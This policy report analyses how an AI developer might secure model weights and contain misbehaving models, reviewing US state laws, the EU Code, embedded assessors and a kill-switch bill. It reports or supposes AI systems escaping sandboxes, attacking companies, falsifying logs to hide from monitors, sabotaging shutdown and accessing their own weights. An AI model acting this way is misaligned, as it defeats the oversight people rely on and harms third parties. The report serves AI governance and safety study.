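| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on misbehaviour | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the run | Keeps the weights from becoming more valuable, but existing checkpoints stay exposed | Stops it in training, but not in other uses | Yes |
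| Locking a checkpoint away | Makes theft much harder, if no copy is missed | Stops it | Yes |
| Restricting who may use it | Little, unless fewer people can also copy the weights | Reduces it | Yes |
| Rolling back | None while the later checkpoint still exists | Removes recent bad habits | Yes, if the later checkpoint is kept |
| Deleting | Ends the risk, if no copy remains | Ends it | No |

OpenAI moved the checkpoints for the whole family of models behind the Hugging Face attack to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys, so that old keys would no longer open the files. These measures complement a pause in training because they protect the weights that already exist. The next model may still learn the same behavior if the company trains it in the same way.

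Restricting access suits a model that is useful but not yet trustworthy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring access for some of them. The company kept most of the model's benefit and learned about failures it would have missed if it had locked the model away, but it had to let the model misbehave first. Taking that risk is acceptable with a model that mishandles office work, but much less so with one that can break into a bank.

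Rolling back is better at removing habits than abilities. Anthropic's three-day rollback in February removed the notes to an imaginary reviewer, and Anthropic also changed the training tasks so the model wouldn't relearn the habit. But Larkfield wants its model to have the hacking skill, so if it returns to a July checkpoint and continues training, the model will regain the skill by August.

Deletion is the only measure that permanently removes the risk, but in the Larkfield example, which uses invented costs, deleting the finished model would waste $200 million of computing. Deletion also destroys evidence. Anthropic could work out what might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company only because it still had the model and could rerun it. Like locking the model away, deletion fails if someone has forgotten a backup or already distilled the original into a smaller model.

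Larkfield can still delete many checkpoints with little loss. A run may save one every few hours, so there could be hundreds by August 1. Engineers need the latest one to resume training and a few older ones in case they have to roll back. The rest are extra copies that a thief could steal, and Larkfield should start by deleting those saved after the model crossed the threshold.

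## Legal duties and outside checks

Larkfield's plan for its next training run is private, and the managers who wrote it can change it. The law gives outsiders some influence. By January 2027, laws on unreleased weights and internal use will be in force in three US states, and the EU already has a code with more specific security measures. The state laws mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report certain disasters, but they don't require any particular level of security.

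### Three state laws

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It therefore covers unreleased models. The heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

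A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

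The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. It must also report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring must be reported too, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

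New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 72-hour rule. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois doesn't require a framework or yearly independent audits until 2028.

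New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Larkfield's next run will use $50 million of computing a month, so the maximum first fine would equal about 14 hours of that spending. The fines give a company's promises some legal force, but they also give the company a reason to promise less. Larkfield would break the law if it committed to SL4 and reached only SL3, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation if it had committed only to "appropriate security".

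### The EU's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers that don't sign the code still have to comply with the Act by other means. Enforcement begins in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for those already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

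Signatories to the Code must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes the outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is almost exactly RAND's description of an OC3 operation, so the Code comes close to requiring SL3. The Code's definition of insiders includes senior researchers and AI models that might copy themselves out. That definition is hard to reconcile with a standard like Anthropic's ASL-3, which leaves out employees who can get access to the weights.

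The Code also lists specific measures, most of which a company can replace with others that achieve the same purpose. The company keeps a register of every device and place that holds the weights, and sets alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It reviews who has access at least every six months, limits how fast interfaces can send out data, and runs models in sandboxes. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Larkfield already makes this comparison every few months.

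One commitment allows signatories to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and doesn't have to give the EU's AI Office its full report on a model until it puts the model on the market. Larkfield's weights could be worth stealing for months before the office receives that report.

| Rules | Who must report incidents | Main duties on weights and internal use | Deadline |
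|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Published framework, regular summaries of internal risks | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, offered or run partly in the state | The same, with a more detailed framework | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same as in California | Summaries of internal risks, then a framework and yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours |
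| EU Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A stated security goal and measures to meet it | 5 days for stolen weights or a serious cyberattack |

### Two events that might go unreported

Suppose Larkfield is large enough for all these rules to apply, has signed the Code and sells other models in Europe. On March 1, 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the complete weights of the hacking model. Nobody knows who has them, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has been hurt.

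None of the three states would require a report. If the thief later used the model to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the duty to report would begin only once Larkfield learned that its model was involved. Under the Code, Larkfield would have to send the AI Office an initial report by March 6, updates at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

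In the other event, an agent taking a hacking test escapes its sandbox, breaks into a shipping company's server and copies customer records, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries. The state laws count an unsupervised cyberattack by a model among the possible causes of a catastrophe, but their threshold is $1 billion, so the break-in alone would probably not require a report.

The answer could change if the agent had falsified its logs to hide from Larkfield's monitors. The exemption for tests covers those designed to provoke deception, not those designed to measure hacking. Larkfield would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it would have an interest in concluding that it did not.

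| Rules | Weights stolen, no known harm | Escape into another company, no injuries |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Probably none, or 15 days if the model deceived Larkfield in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois | No report | Probably none, or 72 hours on the same condition |
| EU Code | 5 days | 5 days if the breach is serious, 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

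The European answers are open to dispute. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so Larkfield might argue that the stolen customer records don't amount to a serious breach. The Code covers development before a model goes on sale, but a company could also dispute whether the Code covers a model the company never intends to sell in Europe.

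Every reporting deadline starts when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a five-day deadline would have started only then. A developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report too late to help anyone.

The states should require a report whenever someone takes a dangerous model's weights, even if no one has been hurt. A report is most useful before the first injury, while few people have a copy and the police might still find them. If the rule covered only confirmed or strongly suspected copying, officials would not receive a report of every failed login.

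### Evidence that a company can't publish

A full description of Larkfield's defences would help a thief plan an attack. The state laws therefore let companies protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety by removing details from what they publish. A company that does this must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a company is following its framework.

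Illinois is trying to fix this with audits. Its act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version.

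The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether a thief could get in. If Larkfield's framework promised only SL2 for its hacking model, an honest auditor could find full compliance. Larkfield would also choose the auditor, and could switch to a more lenient one the next year. It may have few auditors to choose from. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

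A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, checks the defences directly. If the testers reach the weights, the defences have a flaw, whatever the company's documents say. How much a failed attempt shows depends on how hard the testers tried. Two people working for two weeks put in 20 working days, while ten people working for four months, which is closer to an OC3 operation, put in about 800. Larkfield can't show that it is at SL3 by withstanding a test with a fortieth of the effort. Commercial teams also can't imitate everything a state would do.

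Larkfield could still publish much about its security without helping a thief. It could disclose what class of attacker it aims to stop, who tested its defences, how long they had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights. It could also disclose how many serious flaws remained after its own deadline for fixing them. An outsider could learn more from these facts than from a long list of security products.

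Employees can also supply evidence. Illinois bars developers from punishing staff who tell the authorities about serious catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. These protections cover only people whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside that group who notices a forgotten copy of the weights would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

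### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors work inside a company, where they can see how it behaves between audits. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. An outsider given only the finished model can't tell, for example, whether anyone reads the alerts.

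Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

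METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such access can give the public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they usually can't tell from a company's own redacted report.

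OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

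Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. Assessors can still uncover a badly designed test during a six-week visit, but that is too short to show whether a company keeps its promises when a launch is late.

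OpenAI says its programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This helps with escape, since a model that can fool its monitors is harder to contain, but it doesn't show whether an intruder or an employee could copy the weights. METR's broader access at Anthropic may let it see some security practices, but its November assessment was about how much AI speeds up research. The people with the best access have so far published mostly on how models behave. RAND's reviews of security are disputed, and Anthropic says they were done without access to its internal systems.

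Larkfield should give one independent team the job of testing its containment. The team could search for copies missing from the register, count the people who can read the weights, and try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights. Team members would be insiders whom a spy could recruit, so they should work under supervision and without permission to copy the real weights.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

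In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

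After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to shut the model down, then inspect the company to check that it had complied. The company would have to preserve the weights and records as evidence, so the weights could still be stolen. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, more than most companies would gain by doing so.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger the emergency powers. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, before the break-in became public, so the bill's drafters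 could not have had that case in mind.

Some exemption makes sense, because testers try to provoke sabotage and deception, and a company that had to report every success might test less. But under the bill's wording, OpenAI's September escape might count as a covered incident, since it happened in a training run, which isn't obviously a structured test, while the far more damaging July attack would not. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being red-teaming once the agent leaves the "controlled environment" that the bill requires, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by exempting only what stays inside the test environment.

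The bill would also do little about theft. Stealing weights is not by itself a covered incident, and a company's off switch has no effect on a stolen copy. The bill had not passed by August 6, when Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) quoted him as saying Congress needed to get it "across the finish line this year".

### Government help against other governments

The argument for government help is that it provides things a company can't buy. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting Larkfield, or that a job applicant works for one. The agency's hackers could test Larkfield's defences with methods no commercial firm has, and the police can arrest a spy whom Larkfield could only dismiss. A stolen hacking model would mostly harm people outside the company, so it is reasonable for the public to pay for part of the protection.

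Officials who help guard a model may also want to control it. A government has its own uses for a model that can break into computers, and an agency that approves a laboratory's buildings and staff has a lot of influence over what the laboratory does. Secrecy makes that influence harder to check, because the public cannot see the results of a classified security review, even if they reassure officials. A foreign customer may also trust a model less if another country's intelligence service helps run the building where it is kept.

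Government restrictions can also affect more people than they target. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers until July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls. The cutoff may also have stopped people who were using the models to repair software.

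These worries are a reason to define the help narrowly. Agencies could warn Larkfield about threats, vet its most trusted staff and test its defences by attacking them, while the company kept control of the weights. The Kill Switch bill requires the government to report each emergency order to Congress and lets the company challenge the order in court. Both safeguards would also suit a broader arrangement.
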